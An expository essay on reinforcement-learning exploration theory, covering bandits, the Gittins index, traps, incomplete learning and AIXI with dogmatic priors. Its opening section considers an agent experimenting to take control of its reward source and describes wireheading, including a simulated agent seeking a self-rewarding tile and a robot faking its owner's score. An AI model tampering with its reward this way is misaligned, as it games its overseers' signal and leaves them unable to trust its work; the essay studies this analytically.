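# Whether Advanced Agents Explore to Learn About Their Reward

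## What an agent can be uncertain about when it learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. The agent receives a number that measures how well it is doing, called the reward, and has to learn from experience which behaviour leads to high reward. Because it doesn't know this at the start, it repeatedly has to choose between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means repeating actions that have led to high reward so far. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from it, even though it is expected to bring less immediate reward.

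One argument about advanced AI holds that a capable agent that is unsure what produces its reward would experiment to find out, and would eventually take control of the source. Whether it would experiment depends on what it is unsure of and how much it could lose from a bad experiment.

### The agent and its environment

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at every time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions drive its motors and whose observations come from its cameras, while a human supervisor or a checking module supplies the reward. Such a robot might clean a flat while its owner looks round from time to time and sends it a score between 0 and 1 from a phone. The environment is whatever returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's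 actions, so here it includes the floor, the phone and the owner. The robot's history is the record of everything it has done and received so far.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every possible history, the action to take or the probabilities of the various actions. "Vacuum when the camera shows crumbs, otherwise stay on the charger" is a policy. Its value is the reward that the agent can expect from following it from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Theorists need this discounting because an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. Under the commonest scheme, geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead has the weight γ^k for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a score that arrives in ten steps counts for about 35% of one that arrives now. Written out, the value is

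V = (1 − γ) × expected total of (r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …)

where r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1, so a robot that is sure of a score of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

Discounting also determines how far ahead an agent looks. Its effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a small share of the total weight remains. If that share is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99. A robot with the shorter horizon has almost no reason to spend fifty steps looking for a better mop. Geometric discounting keeps the horizon constant, but Leike lists other schemes under which it grows as the agent ages. For example, with weights that fall as 1/t², the 1% horizon at step t is roughly 99t steps.

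### Two levers

The simplest setting in which exploring competes with exploiting is the multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers. The agent observes only its reward, which depends only on the lever it has just pulled. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two levers. The better lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the worse lever does so with probability 1/3. An agent that knew which lever was better would pull it every time.

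Suppose the agent does not know which lever is better, tries each once, and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/9, the better lever pays nothing on its trial while the worse one pays. The agent then never pulls the better lever again, because that lever's average stays at 0 while the worse lever's average, having paid once, always stays above 0. The agent collects an average of a third of a reward per pull forever, half of what it could have had. An agent that alternates between the levers forever learns how often each one pays but still collects an average of only half a reward per pull. This problem is easy to fix in bandits. Leike points out that an agent that explores at random with probability 1/t at step t, and otherwise pulls the lever with the best average, does about as well as possible in the long run, though it is harder to keep the losses along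 the way small.

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment before the agent has observed anything. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each environment's probability by the probability of the observations in that environment, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent knows the two payout rates but not which lever has which, and considers both possibilities equally likely. After the unlucky trial just described, its probability for the truth drops from 1/2 to 1/5, and it switches to the worse lever. Each failure on that lever doubles the odds that it has chosen wrongly, and each payment halves them. Failures are twice as common as payments, so the posterior moves back towards the truth. This happens because, under this prior, evidence about one lever's rate is also evidence about the other's. If the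 agent had treated the two rates as unrelated, it would have learned nothing about one lever from pulling the other, however many times it did so.

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its own posterior. It rates a policy by averaging the policy's value over every environment it considers possible, weighted by posterior probability. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so this average already includes the value of what the agent may learn. If an unfamiliar cupboard might contain a better mop, the value of looking inside includes the higher reward the agent could earn by using that mop. The agent therefore needs no separate curiosity to explore, but how large the later gains must be to justify looking depends on its prior and its horizon.

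### Three things called "learning about reward"

In the ordinary case, the robot sees every score but does not know which actions raise it. Vacuuming under the sofa might earn 0.9 and wiping the windows 0.4. The robot finds out by doing both, as with the levers, and corrects its estimates with each new score. Most work on reinforcement learning concerns this problem, which does not involve where the score comes from. Leike explicitly sets that question aside.

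The robot may also be unsure what in the world its score tracks. High scores have followed clean floors, the owner seeing clean floors, a thumb moving on the phone, and a certain number reaching the robot's memory. As long as the robot simply cleans, all four explanations predict the same scores, so more cleaning would not help it tell them apart. It might learn more by sweeping the dirt under the rug, or by sending a score from the phone while the owner is asleep. Formally, each explanation is a different environment to which a prior can give a probability, so a Bayes-optimal agent can consider them all without any change to the theory. The theory fits the explanation about memory least well, because the standard loop treats the agent as separate from its environment. Leike considers this accurate for an algorithm that plays chess but often false for a machine that is itself part of the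 world.

The answer matters because, if reward depends on the signal rather than the floor, the most efficient way to get it is to tamper with the mechanism that delivers it. Researchers call this wireheading, after an experiment in which rats could push a button to stimulate the reward centre of their own brains. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulated a small case in which a Bayesian agent searched a grid for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile altered the agent so that everything it perceived afterwards was maximally rewarding. Once this tile came within the agent's planning horizon of six steps, the agent abandoned its search and went straight there. But the agent's plans already took the tile's effect into account, so the simulation does not show whether an agent unsure of the effect would give up any reward to find out.

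Without the phone, the robot receives no score and has to infer how the owner wants the flat kept from what people ask for or do, such as repeatedly moving the vase back to the window. Aslanides distinguishes reinforcement learning from inverse reinforcement learning or imitation learning, in which the agent receives a record of behaviour and must infer from it how to act. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter write an agent's goal as a utility function over histories. A visible reward is the special case in which the utility at each step is the reward received. The robot without a phone does not know its utility function and will not receive a low score if it guesses wrongly. Rearranging the furniture would teach it nothing about its goal unless a person reacted, so exploring here means asking and watching at least as much as trying things out.

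### Traps and ergodic environments

A failed experiment with a mop loses the robot a few points, but an experiment at the top of the stairs may lose it all the reward it would ever have earned. A trap is a situation in which reward is permanently low and no action lets the agent escape. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives about the smallest possible example. As long as the agent takes action a, it receives 1 at every step. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot find out safely. In at least one of the two, any algorithm's regret, the gap between the reward it earns and the reward the best policy would have earned, grows in proportion to time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025),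 in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, and the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

Much of the theory avoids the difficulty by considering only ergodic environments, in which every state stays reachable from every other. (Leike calls this property "weakly communicating" and reserves "ergodic" for environments in which every policy eventually gets from any state to any other.) Every mistake in such an environment is reversible, which makes performance guarantees possible. For example, Leike cites a bound for environments with S states and A actions. After t steps, regret is at most of the order of d·S·√(A·t), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the diameter d is the number of steps that a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other.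 Because √t grows more slowly than t, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the environment contains a trap, no path leads out of the trap, so d is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

The assumption also permits simple algorithms. An agent that can always return to earlier states can explore by favouring the states it has visited least. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2012 paper, gives this simplicity as one reason exploration methods rely on ergodicity. It adds that most physical systems would break before such a method had explored to any reasonable extent. Leike observes that video games hide the problem because an agent that loses starts the same game again.

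According to Cohen and colleagues, an algorithm that wrongly assumes one kind of noise often fails only slightly, but one that wrongly assumes an ergodic world may fail catastrophically, because it disregards the possibility of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues consider training agents only where every error is recoverable, but argue that sufficiently general agents will still encounter unfamiliar situations after deployment. That seems right for the household robot, since a guarantee that holds only when errors are recoverable is little help near a staircase, where a fall could do permanent damage.

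Whether an agent avoids a trap can depend on how far ahead it plans. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and yields 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, and it yields about 89 points on average. The direct route is better on a single trip, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. Without discounting, the safe route's expected total overtakes the direct route's at the 23rd trip. A robot that planned only twenty trips ahead would therefore take the direct route even if it knew all these numbers. Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a related statistical sense, for rewards whose average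 over many copies of an agent equals the long-run average for a single one. The direct route's rewards are not ergodic in this sense either.

### AIXI, and two questions about exploring

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the reference model for agents in environments that need not be ergodic. It is an idealised Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments, those whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Each environment has prior weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each additional bit halves the weight and simpler environments start out more likely. The weights depend on the choice of programming language (more exactly, of universal Turing machine), and no computer can run AIXI exactly. Leike recommends treating AIXI as a description of a strong agent that leaves out the computational details,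 not as a plan for building one. The environments AIXI considers possible include some with traps, and some in which the phone determines the score instead of the floor.

If "rational" means Bayes-optimal, a rational agent explores whenever exploring has the higher expected reward. Leike often treats the Bayes-optimal agent as the best exploiter, but warns that this is not strictly true, since the agent explores when doing so is Bayes-optimal.

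Being uncertain does not guarantee that an agent explores enough to learn the truth. Leike proves that if the agent's prior gives the true environment positive probability, the value it expects from the policy it is following converges, with probability 1, to that policy's actual value. The theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes. The household robot may learn to predict the reward from its cleaning round very accurately and still be wrong forever about the cupboard, because it believes the cupboard is not worth opening and so never receives the evidence that would correct that belief. AIXI can fail in the same way. Aslanides and colleagues report that it does not, in general, explore enough for its value to approach the best it could attain.

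## When exploring is worth its cost

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only while it expects to gain more from what it learns than it gives up by exploring. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the expected gain from information is never negative, but that gain can still be smaller than what the agent gives up to get it.

### Information that costs nothing

Good's note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, is three pages long. It concerns an agent that has to choose one of several acts and can first make an observation for free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. An agent that chooses without looking has to take the same act whatever the observation would have shown, so it takes the act with the highest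 average utility over all the possible results. An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result. That act is at least as good, given the result, as the one the agent would have taken blind, so the average over results is at least as high too. In symbols, with E for the possible results and a for the acts,

Σ_E P(E) × max_a U(a | E) ≥ max_a Σ_E P(E) × U(a | E)

where U(a | E) is the expected utility of act a given result E. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information. It is zero if a single act is best whatever the result, and positive otherwise.

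In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the example of a bet on a horse that wins or loses one dollar. Suppose the horse has an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster backs the horse half the time, and it wins 70% of the races in which he backs it and 30% of the others. An agent that bets only when the tip is favourable expects to gain 20 cents. If the two figures were 80% and 60%, the agent would do best to bet whatever the tip, so the tip would be worth nothing.

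The theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and know in advance that it will do so. The observation must require no money, time or missed opportunities, and making it must not change anything that affects whether the acts succeed. Reading a thermometer before choosing a coat meets this last condition. Asking a rival about his plans before making him an offer may not, because the question could change his plans.

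Ahmed and Salow argue that the agent must also learn exactly which of the possible results occurred. Their counterexample is an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so the viewer thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. A bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar then looks attractive but is certain to lose. When the number is even, a bet on "odd" misleads the viewer in the same way, so anyone offered both bets would do better not to look. The example assumes that people can receive evidence without knowing precisely what it is, and Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this. The theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are not precise probabilities, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*,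 but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended it to agents that learn from uncertain evidence.

For agents like those described so far, with a precise prior and exact observations, whether exploring is worthwhile depends most on how much reward they give up to do it. An agent in a bandit problem learns about a lever by pulling it, and it can't pull a better lever in the same step.

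### One trial of an unknown arm

Suppose an agent faces a bandit problem with two options, called arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The unknown arm gives either 0.9 at every step or 0.1 at every step, and the agent assigns probability p to its being 0.9. One pull of the unknown arm reveals which it is.

With N steps left, including the present one, the agent compares keeping to the known arm with trying the unknown arm once and then using whichever is better. If the unknown arm pays 0.9, the agent stays with it and gains 0.4 over the known arm at each of the N steps. If it pays 0.1, the agent loses 0.4 once and goes back. (It could not go back if the arm led into a trap.) The trial is therefore worthwhile when

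p × 0.4 × N > (1 − p) × 0.4, that is, when p > 1/(N + 1).

p must exceed 0.5 with one step left, about 0.09 with ten, and about 0.01 with a hundred. When p is below 0.5, the left side of the first inequality is the value of free information about the arm under Good's theorem, and the right side is the expected reward lost by getting that information through a trial.

At p = 0.2, the first pull of the unknown arm gives an average reward of 0.26, about half that of the known arm. But with ten steps left, the plan that starts with this pull has an expected total reward of 5.48, even without a curiosity bonus, compared with 5 for always pulling the known arm. Delay makes the trial less attractive because it leaves the agent fewer steps to use a good arm. At p = 0.2, the trial stops being worthwhile once four steps remain. The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about, so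 it applies equally to a new mop and to an experiment on the source of reward.

Geometric discounting has the same effect as a limited number of steps. In this example, a discount factor γ gives the same threshold as N = 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to 100.

A short-sighted agent declines to try the unknown arm because it ignores most of the potential gain. An agent that counts only its next reward has N = 1, so it pulls the unknown arm only if it already expects a higher reward from that arm than from the known one. An agent that plans further ahead can make the same mistake. Suppose it has 100 steps left but plans only ten steps ahead at each step, and p = 0.05. Because p is below the ten-step threshold of 0.09, the agent pulls the known arm. This teaches it nothing about the unknown arm, so p stays at 0.05 and the agent makes the same choice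 at every later step. An agent with the same beliefs that planned over all 100 steps would pull the unknown arm first and expect about 1.6 more total reward. If the unknown arm's reward is really 0.9, the short-sighted agent misses out on a total of 40.

### Noisy rewards and the Gittins index

Now suppose the unknown arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. A good arm gives 1 with probability 0.9, and a bad arm with probability 0.1. The average rewards are the same as before, but one pull no longer reveals whether the arm is good, because a good arm gives 0 on a tenth of its pulls. After each result, the agent has to decide whether another pull is worth the reward it might give up. That depends on how it would respond to the next result, and so on until the last pull.

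Dynamic programming solves such problems by starting from the last step and working backwards through every possible record of successes and failures. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that the exact solution usually takes too much computation to be practical. In *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Jacko (2019) quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's recollection that the bandit problem absorbed so much Allied effort during the Second World War that someone proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Jacko solved the version with two arms and yes-or-no rewards for up to 4,440 pulls on a computer with about 31 GB of memory. Over 3,000 pulls, with every payout rate equally likely at the outset, the Bayes-optimal agent averages only about five fewer successes than the 2,000 it would average if it knew the better arm from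 the beginning.

John Gittins and David Jones published a much simpler solution in 1974 for an agent that discounts geometrically and has no last step. It lets the agent assess each arm separately. Suppose the only alternative to an arm is a fixed reward λ at every step. The agent may pull the arm for as long as it likes and then switch permanently to the fixed reward. If λ is low, it will start with the arm, and if λ is high, it will take the fixed reward immediately. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) defines the arm's Gittins index as the critical value of λ at which it becomes optimal to take the fixed reward from the beginning.

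The agent calculates this index for every arm and pulls the arm with the highest. It then updates its posterior for that arm and recalculates that arm's index. The other indices stay the same because the agent has learned nothing about the other arms. *The Gittins Index* (2025) states the strong form of the theorem, which is that a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an arm with the highest index.

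There is also a formula for the index. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) presents it in terms of a stopping time, the point at which the agent gives up on the arm:

index = highest value, over all rules for stopping, of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of steps before stopping)

The index is easy to calculate for the arm without noise. Let p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The best rule is to stop after one pull if the arm gives 0.1 and otherwise to continue forever. Continuing forever gives a discounted total reward of 9 over 10 discounted steps, and stopping after one pull gives 0.1 over one step. The index is therefore (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), or about 0.67. The agent would give up a certain 0.6 per step to try an arm that gives 0.26 on average, because it can keep the arm if it is good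 and drop it otherwise. With γ = 0 the index falls to 0.26, the plain average, and with γ = 0.99 it rises to 0.87.

Greater uncertainty about an arm also raises its index. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) calculates indices for an agent with two steps left. An arm whose unknown average has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1 has an index of about 0.195. If the variance is 1/2, the index is about 0.113.

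The theorem requires that pulling one arm gives no information about another. It also requires geometric discounting over an infinite number of steps, although a version of the index for a fixed number of steps is close to optimal. In the same two-step example, the index rule chooses the less uncertain arm once that arm's expected average exceeds about 0.082, while the Bayes-optimal agent chooses it only above about 0.116. In experiments with two arms and few steps, the index rule and the Bayes-optimal agent behaved almost identically.

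### Settling on the worse arm

An agent that follows the optimal policy can still abandon the better arm and never return to it, which economists call incomplete learning. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent initially gives the noisy arm an even chance of being good. The noisy arm's index drops below 0.5, the known arm's fixed reward, when the agent's probability that the noisy arm is good falls below about 0.118. A failure on the first pull lowers this probability from 0.5 to 0.1, so the agent switches to the known arm. Pulling the known arm provides no evidence about the noisy arm, so the probability stays at 0.1 and the agent has no reason to switch back.

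More generally, this agent gives up the first time failures outnumber successes. If the arm is good, this happens with probability 1/9, mostly on the first pull, and the agent then earns 0.5 per step forever when it could have averaged 0.9. A more patient agent demands more evidence before it gives up:

| Discount factor γ | Gives up when the probability of a good arm is below | Excess of failures needed | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
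|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.118 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 2 | 1/81 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 3 | 1/729 |

The agent knows these chances before it starts and accepts them. It could reduce the risk by making a few more pulls after each run of failures, but it expects those pulls to lose more reward than they would gain.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought this problem into economics. His seller does not know how many customers will buy at each price, and treats the possible prices as the arms of a bandit. Rothschild showed that a seller who experiments optimally can still end up charging the worse price forever. The mechanism is similar, although neither arm is known in advance. As the seller keeps charging one price, the index of that price settles at its true average profit. If a few slow days have left the index of the better price below that level,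 the seller never charges it again. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* adds that a seller may learn even less if the buyer anticipates how the seller will use the information. In one of the equilibria it studies, the seller never begins with an informative price.

Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, later traced incomplete learning to discounting, using a general model where following the Gittins index is optimal. An agent has to pull every arm infinitely often to be sure of identifying the better one, and a discounting agent may have no reason to. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves a similar result for an agent choosing between a safe arm and a risky one, whose beliefs converge to the truth if and only if it spends unlimited time on the risky arm. The difficulty disappears as the discount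 factor γ approaches 1. Jacko reports a result by the mathematician Frank Kelly that, under a technical condition on the prior, the Gittins rule then amounts to pulling the arm with the fewest failures so far. An agent that follows this rule keeps returning to every arm that sometimes fails.

Incomplete learning also requires that the arm the agent settles on give it too little evidence about the arm it has left. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study arms whose average rewards all depend on one unknown number, each with its own known baseline and slope. If no slope is zero, every pull provides evidence about that number, so the agent learns the truth under any policy, and the optimal policy eventually settles on the best arm. If one arm has a slope of zero, so that its average is already known, the optimal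 policy can, with positive probability, settle on that arm when another is better. The agent need not explore deliberately in the earlier example of two levers, which paid out with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 in an unknown order. Jacko cites a 1956 proof that when two known payout rates sum to 1, it is optimal to pull the arm that currently looks better. Either lever provides equally good evidence about which is which, so the agent would gain nothing by pulling the one that looks worse.

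Mersereau and colleagues also bound the value of exploring in their model. Taking the arm with the highest expected reward is optimal once its expected reward exceeds the second-best arm's by more than γ/(1 − γ) times the largest slope times the posterior standard deviation, where γ is the discount factor. The first factor is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99, so a patient agent may keep exploring at a level of certainty at which an impatient one has stopped.

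In a bandit, each experiment gives up at least a fixed amount of reward, so the agent has a clear point at which to stop. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, show that an agent may never learn the truth even when it can make experiments as small as it likes and give up as little reward as it likes. For example, a seller who can charge any price may have two theories of demand that predict the same sales at one particular price. Charging that price teaches the seller nothing. If it is also the best price to charge at some intermediate level of belief, then as the seller's beliefs approach that level, the price approaches the uninformative one, each sale provides less evidence, and the beliefs move more slowly. With positive probability they never reach certainty. Loertscher and McLennan prove that this can happen under an optimal policy if the discount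 factor is positive but small enough, and if the way the price responds to beliefs near the critical level meets certain conditions. They call this a "learning trap", though the seller could leave at any time by changing the price.

Higher stakes can prevent incomplete learning. Klein (2010) studies two players who each have a safe arm and two risky arms, one good and one bad. In the equilibria the paper covers, the players learn which risky arm is good if and only if the stakes exceed a threshold.

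Stopping exploration early is not always justified. Jacko compared several rules for choosing between two arms over 120 to 2,400 pulls, with success rates that differed by 0.2. Rules that always pulled the arm with the higher average to date too often stuck to the worse arm, and their losses grew roughly in proportion to the number of pulls. Pulling both arms equally often explored too much and had the highest average losses. An agent that expects thousands more pulls has good reason to keep testing an arm after a poor start.

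It can be rational for an agent to stop exploring before it knows the truth. Discounting limits how much the agent can gain from being right, even if it will act forever. Having few steps left has the same effect, so an agent that gives the noiseless arm a 10% chance of being good should try it with ten steps left but not with five. Noise also makes exploring less worthwhile, because the agent needs repeated pulls to reach the certainty that a single pull would otherwise give. At γ = 0.9, noise raises the probability at which the unknown arm is worth trying from 0.091 to 0.118. It can also lead an agent to abandon a good arm after a bad result.

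## Beliefs that stop a rational agent from exploring

In the bandit problems above, a bad result costs the agent a little reward, and it then goes back to the arm it knows. Suppose instead that the unknown arm may be a trap. With probability p it pays 0.9 at every step. With probability q it pays 0, and the agent can never pull another arm. Otherwise it pays 0.1, and the agent can return to the known arm, which pays 0.5. One pull still reveals which of these is true. With N steps left, including the present one, a trial is worthwhile when

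0.4 × p × N > 0.4 × (1 − p − q) + 0.5 × q × N

The left side is the expected gain from finding a good arm. On the right, the first term is the one-off loss from a poor arm and the second is the loss from the trap. As N grows, the one-off loss becomes negligible, but the loss from the trap grows as fast as the gain. An agent with a very long future should therefore try the arm only if 0.4p exceeds 0.5q, which means that q must be below 0.8p. For p = 0.1, the number of steps needed rises steeply as q approaches 0.08:

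| Probability of a trap, q | Fewest steps left at which a trial is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 18 |
| 0.07 | 67 |
| 0.079 | 657 |
| 0.08 or more | no number is enough |

Without traps, a longer future always made the trial more attractive, but with traps it makes the trial less attractive when q is above 0.08. At q = 0.1, the trial loses 0.42 on average with ten steps left and 10.32 with a thousand.

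The result also depends on how much the known arm pays, because that is what the agent would lose in a trap. If the known arm paid only 0.1 per step, a patient agent with p = 0.1 would accept a trap probability q of up to 0.8. At 0.5 per step, the same agent declines to explore once q reaches 0.08 and, as in incomplete learning, never finds out whether declining was right.

### A trap behind every departure

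An agent can believe that any departure from one fixed policy is highly likely to lead to a trap. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The weights in AIXI's prior depend on the choice of programming language, so they could construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives AIXI this belief.

A universal prior gives positive weight to every environment in a class that contains all computable environments and some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Let ξ be the mixture of these environments under one such prior. According to the theorem, for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is another universal prior, with mixture ξ′, that makes π's next action the only optimal one after every history in which the agent has followed π so far and π's expected value under ξ is above ε.

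The proof uses an environment ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν returns observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. From the first step at which the agent does anything else, ν returns a reward of 0 forever. Since a program can check the agent's actions against π, ν belongs to the class. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The second term gives every environment in the class some weight, so ξ′ is still universal. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the definition permits. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives ν probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ probability ε/(1 + ε), or 10/11 and 1/11 when ε = 0.1.

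As long as the agent follows π, whatever it observes is equally probable under ν and ξ, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 10 to 1. After a million steps, the agent may know the consequences of π in great detail, but its probability for ν is still 10/11.

Suppose π has the household robot vacuum the living room every morning and do nothing else, and the robot expects a value of 0.3 from this. Both ν and ξ give π this value, so its value under ξ′ is also 0.3. If the robot opens the cupboard instead, it expects a reward of 0 forever with probability 10/11. Rewards never exceed 1, so the value of opening the cupboard is at most

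10/11 × 0 + 1/11 × 1 ≈ 0.091

even if a perfect score were certain under ξ. The robot keeps vacuuming, and it would do so for any expected value above 0.1. Once π's expected value falls to 0.1 or below, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot may have so little to lose that it takes the risk. A smaller ε postpones that point. With ε = 0.01, the robot follows π for any expected value above 0.01.

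The change of programming language can be small. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for ordinary environments become longer by −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is four bits for ε = 0.1. Leike later gave a version of the proof that pairs every environment with a copy containing the trap. The copy receives a fraction 1 − ε of the original's weight, and the original keeps the remaining ε. This version also covers classes of environments that do not include the mixture itself.

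The theorem implies that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's initial value is within ε of that policy's value, whatever the true environment. With γ = 0.99, for example, the 1% horizon is 459 steps, so AIXI only has to copy the policy for that long to come within 0.01 of its value. There are finitely many possible histories of that length, so a dogmatic prior can be strict enough to keep AIXI following the policy in all of them. The theorem also implies that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some prior.

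The choice of prior undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior. The measure can also use a prior under which doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

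A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail at simple tasks. In a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is nonzero. In a sequence prediction task, AIXI receives 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error. With a prior dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, it earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. AIXI succeeds at this task if it counts only its next reward. The threat of lower rewards later then has no effect on it, and it doesn't need to explore because each reward reveals the correct bit.

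Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. They change the programming language so that every program begins with m random bits. Each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action at that step or the opposite one. Averaged over the bits, the agent's actions make no difference to what it observes, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction fails if the agent's lifetime is extended while the language stays the same.

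### Why experience does not correct the prior

The choice of language does much less harm to an agent that only makes predictions. Ray Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence bit by bit, using the same kind of universal prior. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program, and changing the language changes this bound only by a constant. No such result is possible for AIXI, because it sees only what follows the action it took, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

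In a deterministic environment, AIXI can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1/1,000. Its posterior probability never falls, because the true environment assigns probability 1 to everything that happens. Whenever the agent observes something to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the true environment's probability. Nine doublings raise 1/1,000 to 0.512, and a tenth would raise it above 1, so the agent can have at most nine such surprises in its whole life. If it has had all nine, it gives every later observation a probability of more than 1/2.

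But the agent learns from these surprises only about the actions it takes, which researchers call on-policy learning. If an environment and its copy with a trap differ only in what would follow an action the agent doesn't take, the agent can't observe any difference between them, and their relative probability stays at its prior value. This is why the household robot could stay wrong about the cupboard. Leike adds that if another policy explores enough, a Bayesian agent can learn enough from the resulting history to act almost optimally.

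### Stopping when the current policy is good enough

AIXI also fails to explore enough under priors less extreme than a dogmatic one. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring under any prior that the designer fixes in advance and that covers all computable environments. This refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning that its value approaches the best attainable value on average over time.

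Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions, which one can picture as pressing a button in a hall and entering a corridor. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1/2. An agent that enters the corridor gets a reward of 0 at every step until it returns to the hall. The corridor gets longer over time, so that an agent entering it at step t has a value of at most 1/t. With γ = 0.99, walking through the corridor takes 459 steps if the agent enters at step 100 and 917 steps if it enters at step 10,000.

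Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its estimate of its own value becomes accurate in the long run, so its estimate on entering the corridor would have to approach 0. But the true environment is deterministic, so the posterior probability of that environment never falls below its prior probability w. The agent therefore always expects at least w/2 from pressing the button from now on, and a Bayes-optimal agent always expects at least as much as it would from any available option. However small w is, w/2 stays fixed while 1/t goes to 0, so the agent must stop entering the corridor after some step t₀.

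A second environment is identical up to t₀, but after that, entering the corridor gives a reward of 1 at every step. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it makes the same choices. It presses the button forever and earns 1/2 when it could earn 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It can happen once the agent concludes that the corridor isn't worth another visit, even if the agent doesn't fear a trap. A class that contains all computable environments includes some that change after the last visit.

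The proof builds the second environment around the moment at which the agent stops exploring. It shows that every such agent falls short in some environment, but not that it does so in most. Asymptotic optimality is also a demanding standard. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, proves that no agent meets the strong version in all deterministic computable environments under any reasonable discounting. Leike stresses that this result holds only for agents that do not randomise. Under geometric discounting, some agents meet the weak version, but no computable agent does.

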